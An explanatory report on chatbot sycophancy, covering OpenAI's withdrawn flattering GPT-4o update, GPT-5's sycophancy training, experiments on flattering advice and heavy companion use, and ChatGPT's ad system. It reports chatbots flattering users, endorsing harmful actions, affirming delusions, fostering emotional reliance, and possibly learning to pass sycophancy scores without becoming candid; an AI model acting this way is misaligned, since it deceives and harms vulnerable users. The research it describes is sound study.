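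Even an exact figure would only measure how many people show these signs while using ChatGPT, and OpenAI published no comparable figure for people who don't use it. The estimates also date from October, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they don't measure how many people were affected in April. They cover a single week, and the total over a year would be much higher if different people show signs in different weeks.

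Altman wrote on X that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Being prone to delusions is much more common than having them, so the professionals' figure for people who might be vulnerable to constant validation isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's statement about users who already show signs of trouble.

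### A less flattering model, and the complaints about it

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Anthropic, a rival, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already preparing one.

OpenAI made a larger change in training GPT-5, scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model in August. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself after training the model to be less sycophantic, and a model can learn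 to score well without becoming more candid in ways the scoring doesn't detect.

Psychiatrists at Stanford also found improvement when they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, working with Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families. Nina Vasan, who directs their lab, told the *Times* that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had earlier worked with OpenAI on a trial of heavy use, found that GPT-5 still did poorly when people told it they felt addicted to chatbots.

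OpenAI updated GPT-5 again in October. On a set of difficult conversations about mental health, the new version behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, up from 27% for the August version. For conversations suggesting emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the August scores don't represent ordinary use, but they show that a large cut in sycophancy had left other problems in place. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests.

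OpenAI has since worked on the long-conversation problem by giving ChatGPT safety summaries, which help it recognise risks that build up over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that making a chatbot safer doesn't always make it less popular.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that the new, less flattering model was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers and made GPT-5 warmer. Its announcement, which a user quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on OpenAI's forum, said that ChatGPT would add small touches such as "Good question" and that OpenAI's tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The user was already complaining that "Great question!" had started to appear in replies.

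### Code Orange and the return of user signals

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees with access to the company's Slack. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could now choose its personality.

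A 5% growth goal is ordinary for a consumer business, and OpenAI could reach it with faster answers or better search as well as with flattery. The goal is more significant because OpenAI set it two months after releasing a model that it had deliberately made less validating, and told staff that this model was not winning people over. More validation could help them meet the goal.

In December Altman went further and declared a "code red", which Quartz says is the most urgent of the company's three levels. He told staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues explained that these signals include the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They reported that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on this feedback and could now get the benefits.

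Altman may have been right. By then OpenAI had a sycophancy score, which it had lacked in April, to use alongside the feedback. In the example of Nadia's scissors, a large enough penalty for flattery would make the candid reply score higher even with approval weighted at 40%. Outsiders cannot check whether the penalty is large enough. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

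The commercial results were mixed. ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In February 2026 Altman told employees that it was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. Neither report shows how much the use of feedback affected growth.

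### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still build products on it. OpenAI (2026) said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and newer models had gained the warmth that GPT-4o's admirers wanted. By then, only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat, so OpenAI's own decisions partly explain the low figure. Even 0.1% of users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

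People briefed on the decision gave the *Journal* another reason. Officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. Altman had come close to saying this publicly in October, when he described GPT-4o as a model that "some users really love" and that harmed others.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her GPT-4o companion had made her more confident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were rebelling partly because they found the newer model cold.

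Such testimony has the same limits as the count of crises. It cannot show how often GPT-4o helped people or whether another model would have helped them as much. But it complicates the question of what was in users' interests. By 2026 GPT-4o's admirers could have read a great deal about its flattery, and they paid to keep it. This is about as close to an informed choice as the evidence gets, at least for people who were well enough to weigh what they had read. HH's behavior is much harder to defend when the user wanted an honest opinion of a business plan and did not know that almost every plan got the same praise.

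### A mistake or a predictable result

On the charitable reading, OpenAI made a measurement mistake and corrected it. The company withdrew HH within days, explained the cause in more detail than its rivals usually do, and trained its next model against sycophancy even though some customers liked the result less. No published message shows a manager asking for more flattery. HH also embarrassed OpenAI, so it is hard to believe that anyone there wanted a chatbot that praised users' ideas so indiscriminately.

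Critics can reply that OpenAI's process made a version like HH likely to win. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, chose among versions partly by users' approval and return visits, and had no sycophancy test that could block the winning version. The risk was already known. A researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy into its own Model Spec. In 2020, OpenAI staff had seen how attached Replika's users became and argued over whether to let Replika build companions on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the *Times* that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

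Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had cut the time it spent on safety tests. Ten days before it finished releasing HH, OpenAI also dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it checks for before a release. These facts are consistent with OpenAI rushing, but they don't show that the missing staff or checks would have stopped HH. Much of that safety work concerned more extreme dangers than a flattering tone.

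The view that OpenAI made a mistake explains the release of HH well. It explains the return to GG less well, because by then OpenAI knew what was wrong and accepted a milder version of the problem in exchange for better mathematics and coding. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI turned back to user signals within eight months. Competition explains both decisions more simply, without assuming that OpenAI intended to manipulate anyone. OpenAI has said that it does not measure success by time spent, but its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) confirms that it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

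OpenAI's incentives therefore made a mistake like the April update likely, and those incentives remain. The company's sycophancy test protects users only if failing it can stop the release of a version that brings more people back. The best evidence of this would be a list of the versions that raised return visits but failed the test, and OpenAI's decision on each.

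## Studies of agreeable chatbots and of heavy use

The flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn update was so extreme that users posted screenshots of it. Outside researchers have measured milder flattery in ordinary chatbots and tested how it affects people who ask for advice. Others have followed heavy users to see whether they become lonelier. The findings on flattery are much more reliable than those on heavy use, because researchers can randomly choose who gets a flattering reply but rarely control how long someone spends with a chatbot.

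### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11,587 messages to eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. About 3,000 of the messages asked for advice. Another 2,000 came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. The rest described actions that could harm the user or someone else, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

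A language model then classified each reply as clearly endorsing what the user had done or planned, clearly not endorsing it, or taking no position. Cheng and colleagues excluded the replies that took no position and calculated how often each model endorsed the user in the rest.

People who answered the requests for advice endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with 51% of the writers whom the forum had condemned. The paper's summary gives the overall result as "49% more often than humans". That figure seems to be the average gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the forum's rate of siding with these writers was zero, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

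Stanford (2026) reported in a news article that the models endorsed harmful actions 47% of the time, but this figure counts only replies that took a clear position. A typical model did so for only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions, so it openly endorsed roughly one in ten. The noncommittal replies may still have encouraged some users, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

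The comparison with Reddit is slightly biased against the models because the researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had condemned, and a second group of people would probably have sided with a few of those writers. The pattern still held when the researchers used judgments from paid online workers instead. The models are also ageing, and OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when the paper appeared in March 2026.

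*DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for six dark patterns. One of these, which they call user retention, is trying to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, did this in 97% of the conversations that tested for it. But the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out the behaviour, for instance by having the user ask for a friend to talk to every day, so 97% is not the rate in ordinary use. They acknowledge that their choice of patterns and prompts may reflect their own biases. A friendly answer to someone who asks for friendship is also much milder than begging them not to leave, as some companion apps do.

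Measurements of newer models are scarcer and cover different things. Anthropic's 2026 figures for Claude come from real conversations, but the company measured its own product. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users kept insisting on a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the claim in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model.

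The wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce this kind of agreement. But the test covers only facts, and a model that holds firm on a fact about squares can still tell a user that they were right to keep a friend waiting out of spite. Cheng and colleagues point out that a chatbot can even validate people by contradicting them, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you". Nobody seems to have repeated the Cheng measurements on the leading models of late 2026, so the current rate of this kind of flattery is unknown.

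### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts that the forum had condemned, then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to take their side or to challenge them. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

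Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were after flattering replies than after disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
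| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views. In the last row, belief in being right was about one point higher on the seven-point scale, and willingness to repair was about half a point lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

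People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality, and trusted the flattering chatbot more. In the experiment on real conflicts, they also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. In OpenAI's A/B test, HH brought more users back, which suggests that people act on this preference.

In these experiments, replies in a neutral, machine-like tone left people as convinced that they were right as warm replies did. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted the writer more than those who were told an AI had, but flattery swayed both groups equally. So a label reminding users that they are talking to software would probably not protect them from flattery.

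The experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more contrite. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have had good reason not to apologise, and in those cases the chatbot that challenged them gave worse advice than the one that flattered them. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had condemned the writer in each one, but participants had less at stake.

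### Why agreement can mislead

A chatbot's agreement is useful evidence only if the chatbot would have disagreed with someone in the wrong. Suppose Priya skipped her sister's birthday dinner and thinks there is a 50% chance she was right to skip it. Her friend sides with 80% of people who are in the right and 20% of people who are in the wrong. If the friend sides with her, Priya should think it 80% likely that she was right.

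She might instead ask a chatbot that sides with 90% of people in the right and 51% of people in the wrong. The 51% is the average model's rate on the Reddit posts, and the other percentages are invented. Out of 100 people of each kind, the chatbot would side with 141, of whom 90, or 64%, are in the right. Its agreement should therefore raise her estimate that she is in the right only to 64%. If she thinks the chatbot is as discerning as her friend, she will raise it to 80%, which is overconfident. She can also ask again the next evening, get the same answer, and grow surer still without having learned anything.

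People seem to mistake flattery for objectivity. In one of the experiments on imagined conflicts, flattery had larger effects on participants who saw its source as more objective. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "fair" or "honest".

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes similar results for politics. In three experiments, Steve Rathje and colleagues had Americans discuss topics such as gun control with chatbots that agreed with them, disagreed or had no special instructions. Agreeable chatbots made people more certain and more extreme in their views, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones heavily biased.

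The third experiment separated the effects of validating the user and presenting facts for only one side, which flattering chatbots do together. The one-sided facts made people more certain, and people enjoyed the validation. If this holds beyond politics, a company could keep much of what users like about an agreeable chatbot by having it treat them warmly while presenting both sides.

### An agreeing, a challenging and a default chatbot

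The Cheng experiments used chatbots with special instructions, so they don't show what an ordinary chatbot does. Hall and Hart (2026) included an ordinary chatbot in *Does AI encourage lax thinking...?*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Their 438 participants each chose a relationship issue that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

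People liked the affirming chatbot better than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. People liked and enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the affirming one, and engaged with the issue about as deeply.

This suggests that people who ask a chatbot about their relationship get something close to the flattering version without choosing it. Hall and Hart put much of the responsibility on users' preference for validation, which companies then follow. That is a fair description of how a reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings works. But liking a chatbot more after one conversation only shows a preference at that moment, and the participants could not compare the three versions. Some might have picked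 the challenging one if they could.

Hall and Hart did not show that challenged people made better decisions. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write longer messages to a chatbot that contradicts them in order to defend themselves. The study also covered only one topic and one conversation. A chatbot that always disagrees would be no more informative than one that always agrees, and someone whose partner has just left may need comfort before analysis.

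Companies can fairly easily make their chatbots affirm delusions less often. Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech tested eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with users who held delusional beliefs. An instruction not to reinforce a belief just to please the user reduced the replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. The users were simulated, so the test does not show that the instruction would prevent harm to real people.

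### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of conversation. Participants typed to the chatbot, spoke with one that had a neutral voice, or spoke with one that had a more expressive voice. They talked about anything they liked, an assigned personal topic such as what they felt grateful for, or an assigned impersonal topic such as a historical event. Questionnaires before and after the experiment measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning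 use that is hard to control or disrupts the person's life.

The assigned conditions had no statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded with heavy use. The revised analysis does not support that claim, though it still appears in news articles from the time.

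An expressive voice may still have small effects that the trial missed. About 327 people used each way of talking, and a comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect differences as small as about 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting scores. Leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. An effect of that size would be important for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but this trial would probably not have found it. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it also could not test whether people would have been better off without ChatGPT.

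Most of the attention went to the finding that people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. The researchers had assigned the kind of chatbot but not the amount of use, so this finding is only a correlation. Participants also used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, far less than the hours some people spend with AI companions.

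### Confiding in a companion

People who use companion apps are closer to the heavy users that critics worry about. Yutong Zhang and colleagues released an early version of their study of Character.AI users as *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults about how they used the app, how much they confided in it, how many people they could turn to and how they were doing. Hundreds of participants also donated their conversations.

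How common companionship appeared to be depended heavily on how researchers measured it. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. But about half called the chatbot a friend, companion or partner when describing it in their own words, and more than 80% of the donated chat sessions centred on emotional or social support. People who donate their chats may differ from those who don't, but a company that relied on the 12% figure would badly underestimate how many of its users treat the product as a companion.

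People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among heavy users and those who confided more. People who used Character.AI lightly for entertainment or out of curiosity were no worse off. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that many people "actually feel lonelier engaging with AI". The SmarterArticles essay concluded that confiding in a chatbot has the opposite effect from confiding in a friend.

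A single survey cannot show whether confiding in a chatbot helps or harms people. Someone whose marriage is failing has more to confide than someone whose week went well, so the people who confide most would have lower well-being even if confiding helped them. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* makes a similar point about loneliness, which could cause companion use, result from it, or both.

### When lonely people use chatbots more

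Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is really the cause. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots heavily, which can look just like harm from heavy use. Suppose that 200 of an app's 1,000 users are lonely and that the app affects no one. If half of the lonely users and one in eight of the others use it heavily, then half of the heavy users are lonely, compared with one in eight of the lighter users.

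| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Light users | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |

In this example, heavy users are four times as likely as light users to be lonely, even though the app has no effect on loneliness. If heavy use instead cured a fifth of the lonely people who tried it, the share of heavy users who are lonely would fall from 50% to 40%. That is still more than three times the share among light users, so a survey would make the app look harmful even though it helped.

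In a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot, so most of the students reported both.

Following people over time helps somewhat in telling cause from effect, because a cause has to come first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed their Character.AI users again about a year later. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Neither the people who had used the app more intensively at the start nor those who had confided more were significantly worse off a year later, once the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being and current use.

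The researchers did find an indirect link between intensive chatbot use in the first year and lower well-being in the second. People who used chatbots intensively in the first year tended to do so in the second, when intensive use was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gives a tiny effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which explained much of the association between current use and lower well-being.

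According to the study's subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being, but the second half of the indirect link compares use and well-being that were both measured in the second survey. If a user lost a close friend during the year, became unhappy and then turned to the chatbot, the data would show the same pattern. Time with other people was also measured in that survey, so the study cannot show that chatbots displaced it. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were missing, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them. The researchers adjusted for known differences between those who stayed and those who left, but could not adjust for unknown ones.

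In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Lonely people may turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. The evidence is stronger for the first step, because it comes from the more stable measure.

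In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yunhao Yuan and colleagues compared Reddit users who had started writing about Replika with similar users who had not. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The university overstates the evidence when it calls this one of the first causal studies of its kind, because the researchers matched people on what they had written before. People the researchers interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during grief or after a break-up, and a recent break-up would not show up in someone's older posts.

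### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Some users describe themselves as addicted to chatbots, and several questionnaires are now meant to measure the condition. In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined twelve studies. The studies did not show that people form true psychological attachments to chatbots or robots, or that heavy use is a distinct behavioural addiction (summarised in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

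The review uses stricter definitions than most of the research. In psychology, attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing confidence from them to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot every day without meeting all four criteria. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. A night-shift guard who talks to a companion for three hours and sleeps well afterwards is a heavy user, but a teacher who talks to one for forty minutes, hides it from her husband and has failed three times to stop is closer to problematic use.

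*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) makes the related argument that criteria for substance use disorders can be misleading when applied to a general tool like ChatGPT. At least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction" already exist, all based on these criteria. A programmer who needs ChatGPT all day for work might score high on their questions about reliance. The paper warns against repeating earlier panics about new technology and calls for convincing evidence of harm and loss of control before anyone uses the word addiction.

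The review is not evidence against the existence of chatbot addiction. It covers only twelve studies, two of them not yet peer reviewed, and the researchers do not claim to have found every relevant one. The records of their original database search no longer exist, so they rebuilt and checked the list of studies later. Much of the research also concerned robots and older, scripted chatbots, which cannot hold the long, flexible conversations that today's companion chatbots can.

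A company could also harm its users without addicting them. If a chatbot keeps a student up until 2 a.m. every night, she will be tired at school even if a psychiatrist would not diagnose her with an addiction. The dark patterns that Joshi and colleagues described and the apps' replies to users' goodbyes raise the same questions whether or not users are addicted.

### The experiment that would settle it

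Researchers would need random assignment to find out what heavy use does. They cannot ethically make people spend four hours a night with a chatbot, but they can pay a random half of existing heavy users to cut down, as economists did with Facebook, and compare the two halves on loneliness, sleep and time with friends for at least several months. If the half that cut down became less lonely than the other half, heavy use had probably contributed to their loneliness.

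Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. This is some reassurance about light use, but with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger. To detect an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook, it would have needed about 1,900 people in each group.

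In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues report a much larger trial of about 3,500 people. They adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user and randomly assigned people to the different versions for a month. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. This is the best evidence so far that a company could make people want a chatbot more without making them better off. However, the participants had not chosen the chatbot themselves, and a month is short compared with the relationships some users describe.

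No published trial appears to have had established heavy users cut down on chatbot use for months. In such a trial, as in Project Mercury, participants' expectations could affect their answers. People who give up a companion chatbot may also miss it badly at first, so researchers running a short trial could mistake withdrawal or grief for evidence that the chatbot had been good for them. They would need to keep measuring after those feelings had passed, and to record things like sleep and time spent with friends as well as mood.

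Companies could run a version of the trial more cheaply than anyone else, by randomly giving some users a design that winds conversations down. Chai could have asked a few hundred people in each group of its thirty-day tests how lonely they were and how well they slept.

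## Advertising in ChatGPT and other ways of paying for chatbots

Who pays for a chatbot partly determines whether the company behind it wants people to use it heavily. Every reply uses computing time, which costs money, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Until 2026 OpenAI covered that cost with investors' money and revenue from subscribers and businesses. It now sells advertising too, which gives it a new reason to want long conversations, especially about things people might buy.

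### From last resort to 100,000 advertisers

In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and said he found the combination of ads and AI unsettling. By June 2025 he was no longer totally against ads, though he said that changing ChatGPT's answers to favor whoever paid most would destroy users' trust. Fastline Marketing Group's *What the platform launched, what observers found* quotes his eventual explanation that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay".

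Fidji Simo announced on 16 January 2026 that ads would appear below ChatGPT's answers for Americans on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan (Fortune, 2026). Simo ran OpenAI's consumer products and had earlier run the Facebook app. Two days before the announcement, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its own chatbot, Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said of OpenAI, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue."

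The first ads appeared on 9 February. OpenAI then expanded them to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that annualised ad revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, reached roughly $100 million within six weeks of the launch. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that it reached $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers by October.

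Advertising was still a small business for OpenAI, which took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. OpenAI has promised to always offer a plan without ads, but has not ruled out putting ads on other paid plans.

Users have mostly put up with the ads. OpenAI reported in March that its measures of trust had not fallen and that few people dismissed the ads. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 people polled said they would keep using free chatbots with ads. But people who ignore an ad don't dismiss it either, and people can accept ads in return for a free product without wanting them.

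### How ChatGPT picks an ad

Suppose Elena, who lives in Ohio and uses the free plan, asks which tent to buy for a wet weekend with two children. OpenAI first decides whether to show her an ad. It shows no ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it restricts ads near sensitive topics.

Next, a language model that OpenAI built for its advertising system works out what she wants from several turns of the conversation (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). The system compares this with what advertisers have supplied, including the text of each ad, the page it links to and "context hints", which describe the conversations an advertiser wants to appear in.

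The matching ads then compete in an auction. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, describe it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. OpenAI has not published its formula, but the standard version works like this, with invented numbers:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping shop | $1.50 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
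| Travel insurer | $3.00 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Raincoat maker | $1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The camping shop wins, although the insurer bid twice as much. If Elena clicks, the shop pays only the amount needed to match the runner-up's score, which is 0.90 ÷ 0.9, or $1.00. Advertisers can also choose to pay per thousand views. The weighting makes it expensive to win with an irrelevant ad, but the insurer could still have won by bidding more than $4.50.

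Elena sees ChatGPT's advice with the shop's labeled ad below it. Ads often match the prompt less well than this one. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the search marketing company SE Ranking, found that about one in seven ads was unrelated to the prompt's topic.

The ads have since spread beyond the bottom of the answer. In October OpenAI began placing them next to generated images, and *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported a test of ads that appear while the user waits for a reply.

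### Past chats, memory and customer lists

Published accounts disagree about what information OpenAI uses to choose ads, mainly because the rules vary by country and have changed over time. In the United States, OpenAI has used the current topic, past chats and past responses to ads since ads launched. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also includes memory, the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user, among the things that shape ads. Users can turn this personalisation off.

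*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a stricter version from the end of August. OpenAI uses the current topic, rough location and device type, and draws on other activity only if the user opts in. Pogorelec doesn't name the countries, but this is probably the version for Europe, where privacy law usually requires consent for this kind of personalisation.

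OpenAI later let advertisers target people on their own customer lists. PPC Land, a trade publication, had found the option in OpenAI's advertising system by mid-May 2026. In October, the news site 404 Media bought two ads to see how the system worked, and used them to tell users that ChatGPT wasn't private and that OpenAI hires people to read chats. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that advertisers could upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts.

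OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the files after processing, usually within a day. An advertiser can aim ads at a list only if at least 25,000 people on it match, though it can use a shorter list to exclude people. Cox (2026) did not try the feature, and explained in a newsletter, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, that the test ad used nobody's personal data. The evidence for list targeting is therefore OpenAI's own documentation and its reply to Cox.

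An advertiser that uses a customer list gives personal data to OpenAI, which is compatible with OpenAI's promise not to show advertisers anyone's chats. But the advertiser can still learn something about a user who clicks on an ad. PPC Land found that advertisers can add a campaign's number to the link, which lets them see which campaign brought each visitor. Suppose a lender runs one campaign with the hint "people worried about debt" and another for people planning a wedding. The lender can guess from the link what a visitor was discussing with ChatGPT, and if the visitor fills in a form, it can connect that guess to a name. Search advertising works in much the same way, but people tell chatbots things they would not type into a search box.

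### OpenAI's promises and who can check them

In January OpenAI published advertising principles, promising that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations and that users would have control over their data. It also wrote that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust ahead of revenue. The February announcement had the same headings, but under "Long-term value" OpenAI wrote about making ads relevant and did not repeat the sentence about time spent. The announcement referred back to the January principles, so the omission does not withdraw the promise.

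| Promise | What an outsider can do to check it |
|---|---|
| Ads have a label and appear apart from the answer | Look at the screen |
| Users can turn off personalisation | Find the setting, though not what happens to the data afterwards |
| Ads stay away from sensitive topics | Ask about those topics and count the ads |
| Advertisers don't see chats | Buy an ad and see what OpenAI reports back |
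| Ads don't influence answers | Compare many answers, which gives partial evidence |
| OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent | Very little without internal records |

In February, OpenAI said it would not show ads near health, mental health or politics. But by August it allowed some health and finance ads, and it had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). SE Ranking found ads on 29% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 3% in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search. These were commercial prompts, so the figure doesn't show that ads appear beside questions from people worried about a symptom.

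Outside evidence is mildly reassuring about whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of its ads. In SE Ranking's data, the answer cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.6% of cases, and Search Engine Land concluded that buying an ad doesn't seem to get a brand into the answer. But a low figure alone can't establish that. Companies may buy ads because ChatGPT rarely mentions them, and if it would otherwise have cited them 1% of the time, 3.6% would be a large increase.

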